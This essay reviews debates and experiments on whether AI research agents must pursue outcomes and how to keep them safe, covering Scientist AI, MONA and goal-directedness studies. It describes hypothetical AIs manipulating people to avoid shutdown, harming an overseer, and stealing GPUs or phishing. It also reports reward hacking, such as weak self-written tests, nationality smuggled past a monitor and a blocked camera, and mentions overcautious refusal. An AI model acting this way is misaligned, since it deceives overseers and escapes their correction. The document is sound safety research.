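A commenter pointed out that whether we can switch off an AI depends on what would happen if we tried. An AI that only wants to avoid cases where somebody presses the switch and the AI stays on could do so by manipulating people into never pressing it. Byrnes replied that the AI could also prefer not to manipulate people. That seems right, but the AI would then need a sound concept of manipulation too.

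### Goals that people can refine

A commenter called Thomas told Gillen he doubted that a capable agent's goals are well described as outcomes plus fixed constraints. He suggested that the agent could refine the concepts in its goals and constraints over time, partly through human feedback. For example, a new employee who promises to respect confidentiality learns what is confidential from her colleagues' reactions, and can apply the promise to kinds of information that didn't exist when she made it.

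Goals that worked like this might still suit an AI after it gained abilities it lacked early in training. Thomas thought developers might one day steer an AI towards them by working on its internal representations, rather than relying only on feedback about its behaviour.

One co-author called this a good edge case that the report's definitions didn't properly capture. He suggested extending them so that if the concept eventually leads the AI to pursue some outcome, an observer could treat that outcome as the AI's goal from the start. This would preserve the claim that the AI is approximately consequentialist, but it wouldn't answer Thomas's point about safety. An AI that expects people to correct its understanding of a rule has a reason to consult them that an AI with a fixed rule lacks.

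Suppose the laboratory trained the research agent to use only the resources it had been given, before the agent could log in to other machines. When the agent finds the server, it has to work out how the rule applies. If it was trained to treat people's answers as evidence of what the rule means, it will describe the server accurately and ask. An agent trained to seek approval may instead describe the server in whatever way is most likely to get a yes. The agent might also refine the rule without asking anyone, and decide that idle chips are available to everybody.

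In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes warns that an AI that wants whatever future its overseer would want might resist being switched off, and might even kill her and take her brain apart to learn exactly what she preferred. Feedback can't safely refine an AI's goal unless the AI also accepts limits on how it gets that feedback.

### Pursuing outcomes only in some contexts

*Context-dependent consequentialism* begins with Matt MacDermott's distinction between two kinds of goal-directedness. A system of the first kind pursues one fixed goal in every context. A system of the second kind can pursue goals competently, but the context determines which goal it pursues, if any. MacDermott thinks a high level of capability implies the second kind but not the first, which is much more obviously dangerous. Gillen thinks the second kind is unstable.

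MacDermott asked whether a system could carry out a six-month research project and be capable of hacking into a server for more GPUs, but see no reason to. Gillen at first took him to mean a system that is forbidden to use certain strategies. Gillen agreed that such a system could exist and be stable, but thought that giving an AI the right constraints would be about as hard as giving it the right outcomes to pursue.

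MacDermott suggests that an AI that learns research by imitating people might combine their methods in new ways without considering theft, because theft isn't one of the habits it has learned. It could know how to take over a server without using that knowledge when it plans. He points out that a system can pursue outcomes in some activities and not in others. For example, it might choose chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

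Gillen replies that researchers constantly notice they lack something and look for ways to get it. An AI that has learned to do this in thousands of different situations, he argues, will probably do it when it lacks GPUs. He claims he could find more than ten parts of any genuinely novel six-month project that differ more from the AI's training than obtaining GPUs does. MacDermott said he had no refutation, but he later argued that what a system can retrieve depends on the context. For example, a language model may be able to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer when asked who Tom Cruise's mother is, but not Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

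They also considered an AI whose trainers reward it for research ideas in the style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. MacDermott expected this to change which ideas occurred to the AI but not its goal. Gillen answered that after six months of reading other people's work, the AI might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and try to have more of them. He thought the style would be much more likely to last if it were part of the AI's goal. Good researchers look for their own blind spots, which is a serious difficulty for any plan that relies on an AI not thinking of something.

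Even so, Gillen's argument is better evidence that the agent will look for GPUs than that it will steal them. His list of ways to get them includes asking people for access, as well as phishing and searching for passwords. A general habit of getting what it lacks could lead the agent to any of these. Which one it chooses depends partly on whether its training ever treated off-limits resources differently from permitted ones.

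MacDermott admits that trainers would catch and penalise some bad strategies but miss others. His hope therefore requires that training rarely rewarded unapproved shortcuts. It also requires that, during a long project, the agent either doesn't start to consider all the options it has been ignoring or has some other reason to reject the bad ones.

### Rejecting actions

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which Carlsmith wrote in a personal capacity when he was about to join Anthropic, responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith grants that AI systems may have strange motives, and that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong long-term outcome could produce a nearly worthless world. But he thinks safety depends mainly on whether an AI rejects harmful actions, rather than on whether it wants the same distant future as we do.

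Carlsmith's ideal AI only takes actions that follow its instructions. It obeys now even if doing so will lead people to switch it off and so prevent it from obeying later. Similarly, someone with a strict rule against lying won't tell one lie today to avoid telling five tomorrow. The AI can still work persistently towards a long-term outcome, but it does so because its instructions call for it. In the GPU case, the agent would be running the experiment because the laboratory had asked for it, so it would have no reason to carry out the assignment while ignoring the limit on its resources.

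Carlsmith also argues that such motives needn't be exactly right. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some cases. The second AI may still be safe, because the differences may not matter in the situations it meets. Two honest people can disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy. He compares this to recognising cats in photographs, which probably requires a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible.

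The comparison with classifying ordinary cat photographs is weaker when the AI is judging its own plans because, unlike the photographs, the plans come from a search. The research agent is looking for anything that will get its experiment done, so it may keep finding cases where its idea of following instructions is wrong. Carlsmith discusses a version of this problem, "nearest unblocked neighbor", in which an AI that won't lie finds a way to take over the world without lying. If the research agent refused only to log in to unapproved machines, it might ask another agent with access to run the experiment for it.

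Carlsmith thinks this problem is worst when an AI has very many ways to seize power, so he wants developers to limit its opportunities as well as shape its motives. Limiting opportunities helps, because a rule that wrongly permits one harmful plan in a thousand is far safer when only ten such plans are possible. But a research agent needs a lot of freedom to do its work, and some of that freedom will also let it take shortcuts.

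The strength of the motive matters too. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea for AI, as they often are in human ethics. If the motive is too weak, the AI will break the rule when enough is at stake, and if it is too strong, the AI will avoid even small risks of breaking the rule and no longer be useful. The research agent, for example, might refuse to start any experiment whose running time it couldn't predict exactly, in case it exceeded its share.

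Carlsmith's approach works only if an AI that learned to follow instructions in safe situations keeps following them when it could gain by breaking them. He is somewhat reassured that current systems already behave fairly well in many situations unlike their training. He thinks future systems could safely do a great deal of useful alignment research if they followed instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots. This assumes they aren't behaving well just to get through training, a possibility that worries him a lot. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems that are smarter than humans and have strange motives, and hopes less powerful ones can help find an alternative.

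Developers can train an agent in advance not to take some shortcuts. They could put idle servers and stray passwords in the training environment, then reward the agent for asking permission to use them and penalise it for using them without permission. Gillen agrees that enough training of this kind can make a specific pattern of behaviour always prevail. But when the agent meets a problem its training didn't anticipate, he expects it to try to solve the problem.

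## Whether research can be done without an outcome-seeking agent

If training can't guarantee that an outcome-seeking researcher will keep to its constraints, developers might try to do without one. Several proposals would have AI supply knowledge, predictions or suggestions and leave people to pursue the outcome. To compare them, suppose a hospital team wants to find out why a cancer drug stops working after about six months, and then to keep it working for longer.

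### Many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could become superhuman at every kind of task without any single system that pursues long-term goals. He expects it to consist of services that each do a bounded job with bounded resources and deliver a result. The hospital team might use one service to search the literature, another to design molecules and a third to look for flaws in the designs. AlphaFold already does a job of this kind. Developing new AI is also a collection of jobs, so services could speed it up without any one system improving itself. Drexler accepts that people will build some agents, but he doesn't think they need a general-purpose agent to get the benefits of general ability.

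The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that people who build tools face pressure to turn them into agents. One reason is that a tool has to wait for a person. If the team's services spend an hour on each step and the team then takes a day to choose the next one, a hundred steps take 104 days. A program that chose the next step at once would take about four. Branwen also argues that agents are better at thinking, because a system rewarded for choosing well which data to study, which calculations to run and when to stop becomes more capable than one that never makes these choices.

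The argument about delay is strong, but it is about what people will decide to build, not what research requires. The argument about thinking doesn't show that a research AI needs goals in the real world. A molecule-designing service, for example, can learn which calculations lead to better molecules without its choices depending on anything that happens at the hospital.

Drexler's proposal is weakest when a problem doesn't belong to any of the services. For example, a cancer drug might appear to stop working because it makes patients feel sick and they quietly stop taking it. The chemistry services would go on designing molecules to overcome a resistance the tumours had never developed. A nurse might discover the real reason by talking to patients. If the research team told a coordinating service to find out what was wrong and call on other services as needed, the coordinator would be an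 outcome-seeking agent, even if every service it used was only a tool.

### Explaining without acting

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hopes to build an AI that has broad knowledge but no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. They think removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals, and its only actions would be to answer questions with probabilities.

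It has two parts. A world model generates theories about what caused the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely a given answer to a question is to be true. The world model weighs the theories by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The first term on the right halves with each extra bit of a theory's length, so a theory with ten extra bits of hidden instructions starts out 1,024 times less probable. Bengio and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that hidden goals would enter through the theories, although they say the threat needs more research.

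They also want the system to distinguish what people say from what is true. If a paper claims that resistant tumour cells pump the drug out, Scientist AI would treat as fact only that someone wrote this. It would then estimate whether the claim was true, allowing that the writer might be mistaken or lying.

The system would choose experiments by estimating how much each result would reduce its uncertainty about the theories. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two explanations: the tumour cells pump the drug out, or the drug no longer reaches them. This table uses invented probabilities to show how the calculation works.

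| Experiment | Chance the tumour shrinks if cells pump the drug out | Chance it shrinks if the drug doesn't reach them | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the pump | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Double the dose | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.03 bits |

An experiment that settled the question would provide one bit of information. Scientist AI would propose more informative experiments more often, so it would usually suggest blocking the pump. After a check for danger, people would run or simulate the experiment and add the result to the data, and the cycle would begin again. Nobody can list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to propose them. The generator would learn from imaginary cases in which the system picks an experiment, assumes one of its theories is true and samples a result.

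This is a good method for choosing between theories that somebody already cares about. But an experiment can reveal a lot about a feature of the tumour that makes no difference to patients, so the team still has to decide which questions matter. The method can also overlook steps that only become useful later. Suppose the team must spend three months growing resistant cells before it can test either explanation. Growing them reveals almost nothing, so a system that ranked each step by the information gained from that step alone would never suggest it. The system could rank whole programmes of work instead, but then it would be producing long-term plans. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking such a system for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even if nobody had rewarded it for achieving anything.

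Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. To make this less likely to happen by accident, its designers would have it answer each question with no memory of earlier ones.

The later work on Scientist AI puts the goal in a separate program. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the part that estimates probabilities the Predictor and the surrounding program the scaffold. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, and a Predictor that forecasts their effects.

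The scaffold withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. For example, if the predicted chance of harm is 0.1 per cent if the answer is withheld and 1 per cent if it is released, releasing it raises the log-odds by about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block the answer.

Bengio and colleagues would never train the Predictor on what happens after people use its answers. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training without this feedback is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among possible Predictors, and nothing in the training directly favours them. The proof doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or human misuse, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could still use a safe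 Predictor as part of an agent.

Publishing a forecast can make it come true. If a respected system announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, while a forecast that the bank will survive may keep them calm. Someone or something then has to choose which forecast to publish. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) places this choice in the scaffold, where Bengio and his colleagues want it to follow rules that people write in advance and can inspect.

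A scaffold and Predictor that together cured a disease would still be approximately consequentialist as a whole, so Barnett and Gillen's claim about behaviour would still hold. But their argument that this makes AI dangerous would be weaker, because people would have written the goal down instead of leaving it to emerge from training. It remains uncertain whether such a system could do hard research. The 2026 paper specifies what the process for labelling claims and facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm. In July of that year, LawZero (2026), the Montreal organisation developing Scientist AI, announced that NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and testing the system's core components at scale.

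### Imitating human researchers

Developers could also train an AI to work as human scientists do. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and Soares considered one such AI, which starts by imitating people and then receives further training on research.

Soares thought that training an AI to make important discoveries would almost certainly be dangerous without special precautions. The AI would have to become good at noticing what it lacked and finding ways to get it, and he expected it to learn these habits much more thoroughly than it learned to accept correction. Karnofsky agreed that this could happen, but thought it much less likely under at least some kinds of training. If the AI learned most of the skills it needed by imitation, later training might not have to change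 it much.

Training an AI to imitate people doesn't remove outcome-seeking, because people pursue outcomes. A good imitation of the hospital's best researcher would keep looking for the cause of resistance after three failed experiments. The hope is that it would also copy her restraint, and wouldn't read patients' private messages to find out whether they were taking the drug. But Bengio and colleagues worry that AI systems trained this way may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

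Published work is a poor record of how researchers behave. Papers usually present the experiment that worked and leave out the years of confusion before it, so an AI trained on them would see many discoveries but few decisions to abandon a promising idea. Developers could record scientists at work, but they would need a lot of recordings. Training data would be especially scarce in alignment research because, as Carlsmith points out, the field is young and has few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback.

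Barnett and Gillen consider a case in which developers train a misaligned AI to reproduce known results. If its answer matches the known one, the training leaves it unchanged, so an AI that wanted to avoid modification would have a reason to answer correctly. It would have the same reason to answer an unsolved question well if it couldn't tell that the question was unsolved.

This might work for proving theorems or writing algorithms to a precise specification, where people can check the answer. Barnett and Gillen don't think it would work for choosing research directions, which involves many small decisions that take a lot of work to check. They add that correcting the AI when it gives a wrong answer might not give it the goal of doing good research. The AI might learn to care only about training feedback, and stop trying when it realised a question was new.

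That last worry assumes that the AI already has aims of its own. For an AI without any, the main difficulty is how it handles a problem with no recorded response. It will probably get stuck if it can only repeat responses it has seen, but if it does what a good scientist would do, it has learned to pursue outcomes in a human way.

### Plans for other people to carry out

In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, imagined an AI that is given a hypothetical situation and a goal, and says which plan would best achieve the goal. The AI has to reason about consequences to find the plan, but it doesn't choose its answer to bring about an outcome. Ngo thought this made it importantly different from an agent with a goal of its own.

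Yudkowsky thought most of the danger lay in the ability to find plans that overcome very difficult obstacles. Once a system can do that, somebody needs only a short additional program to carry out the plans. And following a plan powerful enough to change the world can be dangerous even if the planner has no goals.

The hospital team could run into this second problem even if nobody intends harm or deceives the team. Suppose the team asks for the plan most likely to keep tumours responding to the drug for five years. The top-ranked plan might add a second drug that works very well but damages the heart after ten years. The team asked only about tumours, so the search ranked plans by their effects on tumours.

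If the team asked whether the plan would injure anybody, an honest planner would tell them about the heart damage. Scientist AI would have a guardrail that asks such questions automatically. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to consider several reasonable interpretations of a safety rule and reject a plan if it is too likely to violate any of them. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's point about dangerous plans, provided the guardrail is honest and understands the plan at least as well as the planner does.

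His point about the short program is harder to answer, because it concerns how people will behave. A hospital that has to approve each step can refuse one. But if a rival hospital connects the same planner directly to its laboratory and gets results months earlier, the first hospital will be tempted to do the same.

### Approval before results

Another approach keeps the agent but changes what its training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an early action for its later effects, which encourages an AI to set up results several steps ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, test a method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for a human or AI overseer's judgement of how useful it will be. They work at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In simplified form, the two kinds of training choose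 actions to maximise:

Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + approval now

The overseer can think years ahead when deciding whether to approve an action, but she has to decide without seeing what it leads to. On Barnett and Gillen's definitions, this makes earning approval a constraint rather than an outcome.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small experiments. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its overseer checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that its code could easily pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on better, unseen tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

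In another experiment, a model had to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then decided using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their finances only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten applications.

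For example, the model described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, from Welsh to English, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income." The monitor rarely objected. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its decisions.

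The remaining experiment used a simple simulated world in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. An honest solution that takes ten steps would earn 0.90. Blocking the camera with one box and then getting both boxes into the hole, in 25 steps total, would earn 1.75. Agents that took enough later rewards into account learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

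| Experiment | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Easy tests and poor code | Better code, with a lower measured reward |
| Deciding on loans | Nationality hidden in the tone of the summary | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Pushing a box | A blocked camera and two boxes in the hole | One box in the hole |

These results show that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat even when the overseer doesn't notice the cheating. But the tasks were far simpler than research, and the two that used language models had only two steps each. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so a model could still flatter its overseer, or write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. If a model has picked up a tendency to plan ahead elsewhere in its training, MONA stops rewarding that tendency but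 doesn't necessarily remove it.

The overseer also has to avoid judging by results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on what a fixed copy of the model later decided, the hidden use of nationality returned. The same could happen at the hospital if the team waits to see whether tumours shrink before approving a proposed experiment, because the AI would again have a reason to influence everything that affects the measurement. If the team instead approves experiments because they sound promising, the AI learns to propose experiments that sound promising.

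The main drawback of MONA is that the AI won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to produce such a move. Important scientific ideas have often looked wrong at first too, so this is a serious limitation for novel research.

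An overseer can judge an AI's research ideas better by putting more work into evaluating them. She could ask the AI to explain its idea, set up a market in which people bet on whether it will work, or commission a research project to evaluate it. These methods take time, and how much they help depends on the subject. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about people's ability to judge alignment research that they can check by experiment or formal proof. He is less confident about conceptual work, where people mostly have to judge an argument by thinking about it.

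### The four-hour assistant

Barnett and Gillen argue that people wouldn't have that time, using the example of an imaginary assistant that finishes four-hour jobs almost at once. The assistant sounds safer than an AI that works alone for a year, because each job is short and a person chooses what comes next.

A scientist who directs the system and wants to go 30 times as fast in a twelve-hour day needs 12 × 30 = 360 hours of work from it. That is 90 four-hour jobs, which leaves her eight minutes per job to understand the last result and decide what to ask for next. Longer jobs would give her more time for each, but the work she has to check would grow in proportion.

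| Work in each job | Jobs a day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 90 | 8 minutes |
| 8 hours | 45 | 16 minutes |
| 24 hours | 15 | 48 minutes |
| 40 hours | 9 | 80 minutes |

She has two minutes to direct and check each hour of work, however she divides it. With longer jobs, the assistant also has to plan further ahead without her.

Barnett and Gillen argue that erasing the assistant's memory after every job, the obvious way to keep its plans short, would make it useless for hard research. It may spend one job learning a technique that it needs for the next, or many jobs getting to know a large program. Without a memory, it would have to start again each time. They compare it to a scientist who has only four hours to catch up with the Manhattan Project and contribute to it. If the assistant needed three hours of each four-hour job to catch up, it would do only one hour of new work,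 and the scientist using it would have to assign a job every two minutes.

Some problems are also hard to divide into short jobs. If a proof would take a person twelve hours, the assistant might make progress in four hours, but the scientist couldn't tell whether the assistant was on the right track without seeing the finished proof.

Barnett and Gillen conclude that the assistant has to keep what it learns. It can then learn something in one job for use in a later one, so it is planning over more than four hours. If it also suggests research directions, or notices that a result matters to the whole project, it has to plan even further ahead.

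The demand for speed supports their conclusion better than the need for memory, which doesn't establish it alone. A translator remembers words from one job to the next without planning her career around them. Similarly, if the scientist tells the assistant to learn a technique today because she will need it tomorrow, the scientist has done the planning. But she has only eight minutes to plan, in a field where the assistant may know much more than she does. She will probably start asking the assistant what to do next, and then it will be directing its own learning.

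She could also erase the assistant's memory but have it leave notes for the next job, which she could read and correct. Scientist AI's designers say that somebody could turn it into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations into the next question, so notes wouldn't prevent long-term planning, but they would make the plans easier to inspect if she had time to read them. After 30 days, the notes would have to cover 10,800 hours of work, which is more than five years' work for one person. At 250 words a minute, she could read only 2,000 words between jobs, even if she did nothing else.

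All this depends on the thirtyfold speed-up. If she wanted only to double her output, she would need 24 hours of work a day, or six four-hour jobs, leaving her two hours for each. She could read the notes, question the assistant and choose the next step herself. A hospital team that could wait for its answer might get a lot of help this way while people still did most of the planning.

### How much direction people still give

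The AI companies now delegate jobs longer than four hours to AI systems. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and still set the company's research priorities.

If a few days means three eight-hour days, a scientist who wanted a thirtyfold speed-up would need to assign such a task every 48 minutes. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. At that rate, 45 eight-hour tasks a day would require at least 23 interventions, in addition to choosing the tasks and checking the results.

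Anthropic instead estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26 per cent, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the figures deserve some caution.

Even if Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. But 26 per cent is far below the 97 per cent that Barnett and Gillen have in mind. Leading a project can also mean finding the steps towards a result that somebody else chose.

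These figures are good evidence that AI can do substantial research while people choose the aims. They don't show that the AI avoids pursuing outcomes, since a system that works on a task for days has to overcome at least some obstacles on its own. They also come from AI research, where many experiments run on computers and give quick results, whereas the hospital team would have to wait six months to find out whether its drug still worked.

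Carlsmith uses the term "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping automated alignment research safe or good. He observes that people needn't slow the research down before then. They could evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. If the scientist with the four-hour assistant worked this way, a mistake she took a day to notice could already have affected the next 90 jobs.

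## What present AI systems show

If Barnett and Gillen are right, AI systems that pursue outcomes badly should also be bad at long, original work, and those that do such work well should keep finding new ways to reach a result when their first attempts fail. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction in simple simulated worlds. Other evidence comes from AI agents that pursued a result in ways their developers did not intend.

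### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model may fail at a task because it lacks an ability, or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how far models use what they have. They compared each model's results with the best it could have managed:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

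Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the model's expected result if it fully used its abilities. A model that fully uses its abilities scores 1 even if those abilities are weak, whereas a weak model would score low on MacDermott and colleagues' measure even if it fully used them.

The models worked with imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, so building carefully meant measuring each block more than once. For a 9-centimetre block, one measurement is typically out by 0.9 centimetres, while the average of nine is out by about 0.3.

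In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Everitt and colleagues used a separate task, which involved only measuring, to find out how well each model could measure. With five blocks to choose from, two random ones make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.4 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.6. It has gained 1.6 centimetres over random choice when it could have gained 2.4, so its score is 1.6 divided by 2.4, or 0.67.

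In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions, they also had to build the towers one move at a time, while the simulation replaced a fifth of their moves with random ones and sometimes interrupted the models with passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025.

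Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored so close to full marks that the shortfall could have been due to chance.

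The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the scores reflect something general about each model. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well below what it could have achieved.

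Barnett and Gillen's claim predicts that models like these would be poor at original research, because a scientist who measures once and doesn't check the result will often be wrong. In early 2025 they were poor at it, but they also lacked much of the knowledge and skill that research needs, so we can't tell how much of their weakness came from a lack of persistence. GPT-4o shows that a model can have skill without persistence. It built towers almost perfectly when told exactly what to build, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the design.

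These models are old by now, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept inventing the simulation's replies. The tests also covered only goals written in the prompt. A model might put less effort into those goals because its training had given it other aims, such as finishing quickly.

### Moving the goal

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would still head for its goal after they moved the goal, like the cheese in the mouse example. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, which had to reach a goal square on a fully visible grid. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

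The model chose optimal moves less often as the grids got larger and more cluttered. But when Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the starting square with the goal, they found no statistically significant change in its performance. We would expect this if the model was heading for the goal, but not if it had merely learned to favour certain directions.

They then blocked the way with a locked door and put a key elsewhere on the grid. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run, so it could pursue an instrumental goal. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

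A system that chose every move purely to reach the goal would have no reason to detour for a useless key. Perhaps the model had learned from stories and games that keys are worth having. If so, it was partly pursuing an outcome and partly following the kind of local habit that Grace describes. This did little harm on a small grid, where the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs without the door. On a research project, the same tendency might lead an agent to spend weeks on a technique that is usually useful but doesn't help with the problem at hand.

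Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid that included the model's position and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A model that moves the wrong way may therefore be pursuing the right goal but represent its own position incorrectly.

### Plans inside a network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents stronger evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The network learned by reinforcement over 250 million steps of play, with no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves.

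Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

The routes also developed as plans do. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. The network sometimes started with an obvious route, then switched to a longer one when the obvious route was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, the network's plan improved during those steps.

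These patterns might have been a by-product of the network's decisions, so Bush and colleagues altered them to see whether the player's behaviour would change. They designed levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one. Then they changed the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one the player would never take, and nudged it towards the start of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route. The ranges below cover the network's three layers.

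| What they tried to redirect | Success using the patterns they had found | Success using random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The player's path | 90 to 99 per cent | 28 to 34 per cent |
| A box's path | 56 to 81 per cent | 4 to 32 per cent |

When the researchers blocked one route in the network's plan, it usually took another to the same result. This is a small example of what Barnett and Gillen expect. It also fits their argument about stored answers, because Sokoban has far too many positions for a network of this size to memorise.

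This result is the best evidence here for Barnett and Gillen's occasional claims about the inside of AI systems, but it comes from an eight-by-eight puzzle with fixed rules and no hidden information. The outcome the network plans for also lies entirely inside the puzzle, as checkmate lies inside a chess game. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a simple version of Pac-Man and from a different type of network. They leave open whether networks generally learn to plan across all kinds of environments.

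### Consistent and scattered errors

A Sokoban plan has to last a few dozen moves, but a research plan may have to last months. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined how models fail as tasks get longer. A model that keeps making the same mistake may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, while one that makes a different mistake each time is what they call a hot mess.

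They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. For programming tasks, they used records of which tests the model's code passed or failed. The table shows what their formula gives for a single test.

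| How often the code passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The model in the table that is best at programming is also the most "incoherent", because nearly all of its small error is variance. "Incoherent" therefore has a much narrower meaning here than in ordinary English. A high incoherence figure means that a model's errors are inconsistent, but doesn't measure how many it makes.

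Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This might have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

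The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were as incoherent as those of smaller models, or slightly more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias shrank faster than variance. They concluded that the networks learned the correct goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

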